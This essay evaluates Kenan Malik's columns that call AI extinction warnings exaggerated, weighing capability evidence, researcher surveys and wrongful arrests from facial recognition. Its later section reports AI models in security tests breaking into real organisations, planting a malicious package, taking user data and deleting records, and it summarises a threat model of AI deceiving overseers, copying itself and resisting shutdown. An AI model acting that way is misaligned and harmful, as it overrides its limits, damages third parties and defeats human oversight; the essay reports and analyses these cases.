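# Kenan Malik on AI extinction warnings as moral panic

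## What Malik wrote about AI and extinction, and what he was answering

Kenan Malik is a British writer and broadcaster who has argued since 2018, mostly in his *Observer* column, that fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is out of proportion to the danger and is itself harmful. He mainly disputes the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. That idea made front-page news in the spring of 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies and some of the field's best-known scientists signed public warnings. Malik thought the warnings overestimated the machines and drew attention away from the people who build and use them.

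Malik studied neurobiology at the University of Sussex and the history of science at Imperial College London, and worked in between as a research psychologist. Most of his later writing is about race, multiculturalism and free speech, but his book *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000) is about how much science can explain of human nature, a question he returns to when writing about chatbots. He was active on the Marxist left in the 1980s and stood for Parliament in 1992 as a candidate of the Revolutionary Communist Party. He is also a humanist and a defender of the Enlightenment. His humanism and his Marxist background both show in his AI columns, where he objects when people talk as though machines act and humans merely suffer the results, and asks who owns the machines.

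### The 2018 column

Malik (2018) opened *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* with a scenario in which a robot cleaner slips into Germany's finance ministry among the ordinary cleaning robots, does some cleaning, recognises the minister by her face and blows up beside her. He took the scenario from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, then a new report by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and campaigning organisations in Europe and the United States.

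Before discussing the report, Malik dismissed a different sort of warning, from Stephen Hawking, who had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Malik wrote that such fears "don't lend themselves easily to rational debate". He regarded them as fictional accounts of a dystopian future, which people either believe or don't, much as with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

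Malik thought the report was better than that because the researchers considered only technology that already existed or would exist within five years. They sorted the threats into digital ones (cleverer phishing and hacking), physical ones (drones or robots used to cause harm) and political ones (new kinds of surveillance, and fake videos that could sway public opinion). Malik took the list as support for his own view, because he saw everything on it as a more acute form of a problem societies were already struggling with, and nothing on it as a threat to the species. He concluded that AI is clever software that people can use well or badly.

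Malik argued that even these nearer dangers were overstated. He accepted that fake videos of politicians were probably coming, but noted that Photoshop had been around for 30 years and had made the public more sceptical of pictures. He thought people fall for false stories because society has fragmented and because they accept whatever suits their view of the world. He said the plot with the exploding cleaning robot would work only if nobody checked a government building for explosives, and that a person could carry the bomb just as well. He added that the drones then killing people did so mainly in the name of the "war on terror", and that terrorists had turned to driving cars into crowds while the authorities worried about dirty bombs.

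Malik then argued that many of the proposed remedies are as troubling as the threats, a point his later columns build on. Frightened people, he argued, come to accept more state surveillance to keep AI safe, or agree that only a select few individuals and institutions should see some research findings, as he said the report had suggested. He thought that this might be a dystopia too.

The weak point is the beginning. Hawking's and Musk's remarks are single sentences of alarm, which are hard to debate. But longer arguments were in print by 2018. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set one out in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and why people might fail to control them. A reader can go through Bostrom's premises and reject one of them, which is what rational debate consists of. Malik did not address any argument of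 that kind. The *Malicious Use* report also gives his case little support, because it looks only about five years ahead, and the absence of extinction from its list tells us little about whether extinction is a danger later on.

Malik's point about remedies does not depend on any of this. Surveillance and secrecy do harm even if the danger they are meant to address is real, and someone who takes extinction seriously still has to weigh that harm.

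Malik returned to the point the following year in *Our fears will be realised if we become afraid of technology* (Malik, 2019), a short piece about social media that does not mention AI. He recalled that in 2011 commentators had credited Twitter and Facebook with the Arab uprisings. By October 2019 the mood had reversed, and Apple, under pressure from the Chinese government, had just withdrawn an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. Malik thought the optimists and the pessimists both made the mistake of treating technology as if it had agency. He thought it better to ask how citizens should organise themselves to make the best use of it. He also argued that people who were afraid of technology asked companies to police it more closely and so, perversely, ended up with less control over it themselves.

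### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In his December column *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, Malik (2022) had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph in his style and sceptical of ChatGPT, and called the result impressive if stolid. He objected that the program handles words without grasping what they mean. He was worried about fluent misinformation and did not mention extinction.

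Within six months the public argument had changed. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the pause letter). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

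The extinction statement followed on 30 May, from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for any work to stop, which may be why executives could sign it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the statement but had not signed the pause letter. Bengio signed both. Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists often call a godfather of modern AI along with Bengio, signed the statement.

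Malik (2023) replied within two weeks in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, which quoted the sentence in full and named Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio. He asked why people who believed their products were so dangerous kept spending billions of dollars on them, and compared them to an addict who begs for someone to force him into rehab. He suggested that talk of super-powerful machines flatters their makers and helps their profits, while "fantasy fears" hide the harms that AI already does. His example was Randal Reid, a Black man whom police in Georgia jailed after a false facial recognition match. The social scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming the software in such cases for decisions that people made.

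The question about the billions is a good one for Altman and Hassabis, but it fits Bengio and Hinton badly. Hinton had left Google that spring so that he could speak freely about the risks. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had signed the pause letter only two months before, asking the companies to halt. This was exactly the restraint whose absence Malik found so telling, yet he does not mention the letter in the June column or in those of November 2023, March 2024 and February 2025, where he continues the same argument. He therefore answers only one of the two warnings of 2023, the one that committed its signatories to less.

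### After the extinction statement

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and, within days, took him back. Malik used the episode to sum up his thesis: "while fear of AI is exaggerated, the fear itself poses its own dangers." Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, traced the exaggeration to an inflated idea of what the programs can do. This improved on his 2018 argument, which had dismissed the fear as a matter of faith. He was now offering a reason to think the fear mistaken, since a claim about capability can be checked against what the systems can and can't do.

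In the same column, Malik made his main objection to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values or intentions that people want them to have. He asked whose values the systems should follow and what happens when values clash. He pointed out that algorithms discriminate against minorities because their makers train them on records of a world that discriminates. In that sense, they are already aligned with human values. His objection applies to the choice of values, and has less force against the narrower worry that a system might not do what anyone, including its makers, intended.

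By March 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had helped to found, for putting profit ahead of the public good. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, saw the case as a power struggle within Silicon Valley. He coined the phrase "Egbert manoeuvre", after a king in an H. G. Wells novel, for insisting that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and must be left to a select few. This repeats the 2018 complaint about restricted research, but directs it at companies.

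In his two 2025 columns on AI, Malik moved away from extinction. When the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, technology shares plunged. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought Silicon Valley had lost some of its mystique and argued that the industry's "business model depends on hype". The hype he attacks there consists of promises of longer lives and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. In August, Malik (2025) wrote about students and chatbots in *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity*, starting from a 1940 survey of what working-class children read outside school, which included *Jane Eyre* and *Gulliver's Travels*. The headline in the *Observer* was *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*, which reflects his typical view that the culture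 was ready for chatbots before they arrived because it had already come to treat knowledge as something to buy. None of the ten further columns that Malik posted on his website up to mid-October 2025 is about AI; their subjects include immigration, flags and opera.

### How far he calls it a moral panic

Malik has hardly ever explicitly called warnings of AI extinction a moral panic. In its headline for his 2018 column, the *Observer* told readers to worry less about robots and "more about the techno panic", but editors commonly write a newspaper's headlines, and the phrase is not in his text. Malik tagged the June 2023 column "moral panic" when he reposted it on his website. He did not use that tag on his reposts of the other AI columns; the 2018 piece has tags such as "fake news", "liberties" and "terrorism". In the text of the June 2023 column, he uses the word "panic" about faked student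 essays and news reports. For extinction he prefers "fantasy fears". He writes of "a whiff of a moral panic" only in the August 2025 column, where he is describing complaints that students can no longer get through a book.

The term "moral panic" comes from sociology, where it has a more exact meaning than in newspapers. Stanley Cohen made it famous with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the uproar over fights between mods and rockers, two youth groups, at English seaside resorts in the 1960s. In a moral panic, on Cohen's account, people come to see a condition, episode or group as a threat to their society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a simplified, stereotyped form, and editors, clergy, politicians and experts pronounce on it and propose solutions. The alarm then fades, though it sometimes leads to new laws. For Cohen, the thing feared could be real,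 as the fights between mods and rockers were.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, two sociologists writing in 1994, turned this into five marks by which to recognise a case:

- **Concern:** worry about the supposed threat rises to a level that one can measure, for instance in opinion polls, press coverage or proposed laws.
- **Hostility:** people direct anger at a group they hold responsible, Cohen's "folk devils".
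- **Consensus:** a substantial part of the public, or of some section of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious. It need not be a majority.
- **Disproportion:** the fear exceeds the evidence of danger.
- **Volatility:** the alarm breaks out suddenly and may die down just as fast.

Disproportion is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires an estimate of the danger that does not come only from the people who are alarmed or from their critics. When the danger is in the future and has no precedent, people are arguing about that estimate.

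Malik never goes through such a list. His argument, over seven years of columns, amounts to three claims. The first is that AI is much less capable than the people who warn of extinction suppose, so their fear is exaggerated. The second is that talk of dangerous machines hides the people and institutions responsible for the harm AI does now. The third is that fear of AI helps the powerful, above all technology companies, escape scrutiny. Only the first bears on whether extinction is a real danger. Someone could agree that the police misuse facial recognition and that companies use frightening talk to avoid scrutiny, and still think Hinton and Bengio had reason to sign.

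## Whether the fear exceeds what AI can do

Malik calls the fear exaggerated because, he argues, computers manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean. He set out this argument in full only once, in the December 2022 column on ChatGPT. In his view, a computer's program contains rules for transforming strings of symbols or finding statistical patterns, but nothing in it fixes what the symbols mean. People also manipulate symbols when they talk and write, but for them "meaning is everything", and it comes from living in a body among other people who think, feel and talk. A chatbot has no such life, so it can only imitate the form of human language. As evidence, he cited blunders by ChatGPT, which would tell users that nine women can produce a baby in one month or that crushed glass is a useful health supplement. He expected later versions to make fewer errors, but he thought the lack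 of meaning was a problem for any form of AI.

Over the next fifteen months, Malik argued the point more briefly and drew broader conclusions. In June 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had "negligible understanding of the real world", called it little more than a "stochastic parrot", and said that AGI was a long way off. That November he quoted Grady Booch, chief scientist for software engineering at IBM, who thought AGI would not arrive even "in the lifetime of your children's children", and dismissed the idea of machines exercising power over humans as "speculation unwarranted by current developments". In March 2024 he wrote in a single sentence that the models are not intelligent in any human sense, have negligible understanding and "are not about to extinguish humanity".

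### The Chinese room and the parrot

The premise about symbols goes back to the philosopher John Searle, whom Malik does not name in these columns. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding.

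Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Others suggested putting the program in a robot, with cameras and limbs to connect its symbols to things. Searle rejected that too, because the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. Malik is closer to the robot's defenders than to Searle, since he thinks meaning comes from embodied social life. That view is hard to reconcile with his claim about "any form" of AI, because a robot that lived among people would have at least some of what he says a chatbot lacks.

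More importantly, Searle assumed from the start that the man in the room gives perfect answers. If his argument is sound, it applies to a program that can do everything a Chinese speaker can do in writing, so it doesn't show that programs will perform badly.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Malik called the paper a study, but it reports no experiment on this point. Bender had made the supporting argument a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who chat through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus that taps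 the cable, learns the patterns and starts to impersonate one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller were predicting how such a system would behave, and that prediction can be tested.

### What follows from a lack of understanding

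In his columns, Malik conflates three claims: that AI does not understand as humans do, that AI can do little, and that AI cannot endanger humanity. In November 2023, for example, he supported his charge that people overrate AI's abilities by saying that ChatGPT can't grasp the meanings of words. But a lack of understanding doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT can do little.

Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a phone, beats every human player without understanding what a king is or that chess is a game. It is harmless because it can only produce chess moves, not because it lacks understanding. A program that chose actions on computer networks or financial markets as well as Stockfish chooses moves would be dangerous to anyone whose interests it worked against, even if it didn't understand what a market is.

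A defender of Malik could answer that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and that acting competently in situations without these takes the kind of understanding that machines lack. I think this is the best reading of Malik, or at least the one on which his conclusion follows.

 It is also a claim about what programs will fail at, so the way to settle it is to look at what they do.

### What the systems of 2026 can do

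In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help him when he was stuck on a proof but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Just over a year later OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picked out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone assumes, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, with citations that were "often irrelevant and confusing". She also found that the proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers in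 the field had been using.

This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a parrot, which should be good at prose and citations and bad at invention. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then added a note for readers who missed the irony.

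Mathematics is still a bit like chess, though, because a proof is either right or wrong and a machine can check it. Physics is a little less like chess. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, able to search the web and write and run its own scripts, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The physicists had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

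One of the problems resembled a published calculation in five-dimensional spacetime but required the result in four dimensions. Two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is a fair example of parroting. Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas and got the answer.

Some of the findings also support Malik. Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The problems were also what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. As of October 2026, agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves. In the physicists' experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a person would find uninteresting, and they are poor at replacing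 a question that is too hard with an easier one that is just as good. The physicists admit that these are impressions, but they are better evidence than an arithmetic mistake that the agents lack understanding.

AI models also still make silly mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

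Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because earlier models had failed them, so the scores make AI look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. People also made mistakes, scoring 90.8% on the one question they tried from each group. But a person who miscounts mugs has probably been careless and will get it right on a second look, whereas extra reasoning time helped the models much less with pictures than with text.

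Malik's claim about what AI can do is therefore wrong as he stated it. In June 2023 he described what the systems do as "cutting and pasting text", which does not cover a new construction that settles a decades-old conjecture. It remains true that the systems are uneven and sometimes fail unexpectedly, but this is only partly reassuring. Unreliability at each step makes a long and dangerous plan more likely to go wrong, but it also weakens any safeguard that depends on the system behaving consistently.

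### Whether there is any understanding inside

None of this proves that the models understand anything, since Searle's man gives good answers too. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, have tried to investigate this more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the prompt and the answer, Austin, they found internal activity corresponding to Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This suggests that the model reasoned through an intermediate step and didn't just recall a phrase.

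The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model's reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was mimicry, even though the model had not done the sum by mimicry. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

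Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave sceptics a better case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets accurately, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation explains both, but the law they recovered from the model's answers was nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the model had learned shortcuts that worked for prediction rather than mechanics.

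So one model can have something like a concept of Texas, and another can predict orbits without any concept of gravity. "Negligible understanding" looks too strong as a general description, but "not as humans do" looks right. Malik could accept all these findings and still say that meaning takes a body and a community. No experiment on a model's insides could refute that, but then it is a view about what meaning is, and it gives no reason to expect the model to fail at any particular task.

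### The predictions he called fantasies

In February 2025 Malik listed four predictions from prominent people in AI and called them "fantasy claims". He allowed in the same column that AI could surpass humans in specific fields, including "the solving of mathematical problems", which is more than he had allowed in 2023.

Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2025, but it wasn't. Late in 2025, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 9.1% on CritPt, a set of unpublished physics research problems. In 2026, Astra solved nearly all of a set of problems that looked harder to Chandra and colleagues, although they warn that some physics benchmarks may contain marking errors, which could account for part of the jump. Musk was perhaps a year early about calculations of this sort, but he is still wrong about intelligence in general,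 given the mugs and the lack of taste in problems.

Altman had written in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He was more or less right, at least about software. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs, in the same month as Malik's column, and OpenAI made its rival, Codex, generally available in October. Altman also said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Nobody outside the company could check that claim then, and OpenAI has yet to demonstrate it.

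Hinton made the oldest prediction in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The prediction was wrong. By May 2025, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast, according to Steve Lohr in *The New York Times*. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a program can get very good at it without replacing radiologists.

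Amodei's suggestion that AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years can't have failed yet, because the earliest date is 2030. It would also be hard to confirm by then, since a decade is too short to observe whether people live to 160. At most, researchers could have a treatment that they expect to work.

Malik was right to distrust Musk's and Hinton's dates. But he should have been just as skeptical of Booch's forecast that AGI would not arrive even in the lifetimes of people not yet born, which he quoted without giving any argument for it. AGI has not arrived, but three years of progress have made a wait of several generations look much less likely than it did when Malik wrote.

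### What greater ability shows about extinction

Aaronson thinks the sceptics should have changed their minds by now. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalled that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people who once said this keep choosing a new sign to wait for. The complaint has some force against Malik, who in 2023 based his argument on "current developments".

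Superhuman ability can be a warning sign without being a threat in itself, as the chess engine Stockfish shows. For ability to lead to extinction, a system would also have to pursue aims its makers never intended, people would have to be unable to stop it, and it would need some way of killing everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a sufficiently autonomous system might escape control by deceiving its overseers, copying itself and resisting attempts to shut it down. Killing everyone would be harder than it sounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so even a catastrophe that killed billions could leave survivors. This point could have considerably strengthened Malik's case against extinction warnings, but it would have helped him less against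 warnings of existential risk in the wider sense, which doesn't require everyone to die.

Surveys of AI researchers are the nearest thing to an outside estimate of the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest one in November. More than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this finding is about policy and does not estimate how likely the danger is.

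The usual source for probabilities is still a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One version of their question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Individual estimates in 2026 go higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50%.

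Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from the "AI-doomer" point of view. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about outcomes such as extinction in four different ways and got a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. This answers the concern about wording but not Dietterich's objection, because all four versions asked respondents to consider extinction.

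RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, existential threats were not the main answer. That fits Malik's view of which problems matter. But it doesn't contradict the 5% figure, because someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe can still worry more about something they consider nearly certain.

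These numbers are guesses. There are no past cases to base them on, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to the world. But they still cast doubt on the charge that the fear is disproportionate. Even a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people would mean eight million deaths on average, so it would not be excessive to ask that the problem be treated as seriously as pandemics. Malik can call that request a fantasy only if the chance is far smaller, and he argued that it was far smaller on the grounds that the machines could do very little.

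## Present harms and the people behind them

Malik's second claim is that talk of dangerous machines hides the people responsible for the harm AI does now. This could be true however capable the machines are, and his main example involves a program that only compares faces.

### The arrest of Randal Reid

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, Randal Quran Reid was driving to his mother's home when police pulled him over on an interstate in Georgia. They told him he was wanted in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited (Fortune, 2023). He spent six days in jail while his family paid lawyers in both states to get him out.

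According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, thieves took expensive handbags from a shop in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans. A detective at the sheriff's office ran an image of one suspect through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, and got Reid as a match. The detective then applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning the software, attributing the identification to "a credible source". Nobody checked where Reid had been at the time, though phone records later placed him in Georgia. A detective in Baton Rouge used the same identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft. The sheriff's office withdrew the warrants after Reid's lawyer pointed out physical differences between him and the suspect in the video.

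Malik blamed Reid's arrest more on human decisions than on AI. People created and trained the software, and others deployed it. The police accepted the match without question, got a warrant by citing a "credible source", and still refused to doubt the identification when Reid protested. Blaming the software would be what Chowdhury calls moral outsourcing. Malik saw the same habit in headlines about "racist and sexist algorithms", which leave out the programmers, and in warnings that AI will eliminate jobs, which leave out the companies and governments that make the decisions.

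The term doesn't quite fit what the police did to Reid. Malik was complaining about people who hide behind machines. The police left the detective work to the software, but they didn't blame it, because they never told the judge about it. Their application cited "a credible source," which sounds like a human informant. If it had named the software, the judge could have asked how often the software was wrong.

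Malik's list also makes the human checks look more independent of the software than they are. In several other cases, the police showed a witness the matched photograph in a line-up. Facial recognition finds similar faces, so a false match is often someone who looks like the suspect, and the other people in the line-up usually look less like the suspect. The witness then picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed from line-ups tainted in this way.

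Reid sued, and in May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. In a January 2023 memo, less than two months after the arrest, the office's deputy chief had reminded commanders that a match is only a lead and that an arrest needs further evidence.

Other courts have disagreed about how far to hold the police responsible. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a facial recognition match. A judge dismissed her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky was stricter with the police in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports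 the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects police officers from being sued. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The judge treated the match much as Malik would, as something that a person chose to rely on and may have to answer for.

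### How many others

Malik admitted in 2023 that the number of such arrests was small. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 known cases in the United States by June 2026. Osorio's case probably brings the total to at least 16, since Kentucky is not among the states on the ACLU's list. Other counts are lower. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. The ACLU's figure is easier to check, because in April Yu and Wessler named all 14 people they then knew of.

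The arrests on their list run from 2019 to 2025 at about two a year, with three in 2025, so the list does not show a sharp rise. The total has grown partly because old cases keep coming to light. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail from June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. The ACLU made her case public only in 2026. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) points out that American police have few duties to disclose their use of the software. In both Reid's case and Williams's, police concealed it from the court. The true number is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

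Williams's case also shows that Malik was wrong to write that everyone arrested in the US after a false match had been black. She is white, and police had arrested her two years before his column, though he could hardly have known this. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police arrested in 2024 over a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home, is also white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Malik's point about bias still holds, because most of the known victims are black and tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, as well as for women, the young and the old.

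He was also right that Reid was lucky to have a family that could afford lawyers. Williams left jail in December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone and no money. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

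### Whether there is no machine without a human

Malik drew a broad conclusion from Reid's case, that there is "no machine without a human" and is unlikely ever to be one. This is easier to defend for facial recognition, where the program returns a name and a person has to act on it, than for the AI agents of 2026, which can work for hours without anyone stepping in.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth case. In these tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

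People had made several mistakes. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, which the outside firm Irregular had built, left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with its public models, as is usual in tests of this kind.

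The models then behaved differently from one another. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real but treated it as a legitimate target because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then realised that it wasn't and stopped. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude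 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had not yet studied in the same depth.

Malik could easily write a list for these cases like the one he wrote for Reid's. McKerchar takes much the same view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security firm Sophos. A week earlier, he had called a similar break-in by an OpenAI test agent "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he thought the lessons of Anthropic's cases were the same. Anthropic agrees that none of the four would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July, it had described the first three as closer to operational failures.

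By September, Anthropic had changed its view. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

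The best evidence that the models themselves made a difference comes from a recreation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The human mistakes were the same for all three, so they can't explain the gap. Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had connected it to the internet on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty setup was not the cause.

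A defender of Malik could reply that people trained the models too, so the recklessness also comes from people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) anticipated this reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they considered the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, so fixing those failings would be enough. They argued that if every counterexample counts as a human failing once it is traced back far enough, the argument is true of any technology and is no help in deciding what to do. To be useful, it has to be specific about which failing is to blame. In Reid's case that is easy, because a detective could have checked where he was. But when Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for what had led the model to reason as it did, it found no single cause.

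Malik's slogan therefore holds as a claim about responsibility, because Anthropic built the models, chose to run them without safeguards, and should answer for what they did. But as an explanation of what happened, the slogan leaves out the part that differed from model to model. Blaming people is also not always more honest. The July version placed the fault in a test environment built by another company, while the September version placed it in Anthropic's own product.

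Police use of facial recognition gives a reason not to rely too heavily on human checks. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department in the Kentucky case had a policy against treating a match as proof of identity, and Yu and Wessler found that officers elsewhere have kept ignoring such rules. If officers won't make a phone call to check a match, it is hard to be confident that people will reliably supervise systems that work faster than they do and run for hours.

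### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Malik thought Reid's case should be at the heart of the debate about AI, and that "fantasy fears" were helping to keep it out. Many others said something similar in 2023. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper written in reply. If this distraction claim is right, the more people hear about extinction, the less they will care about everything else AI does.

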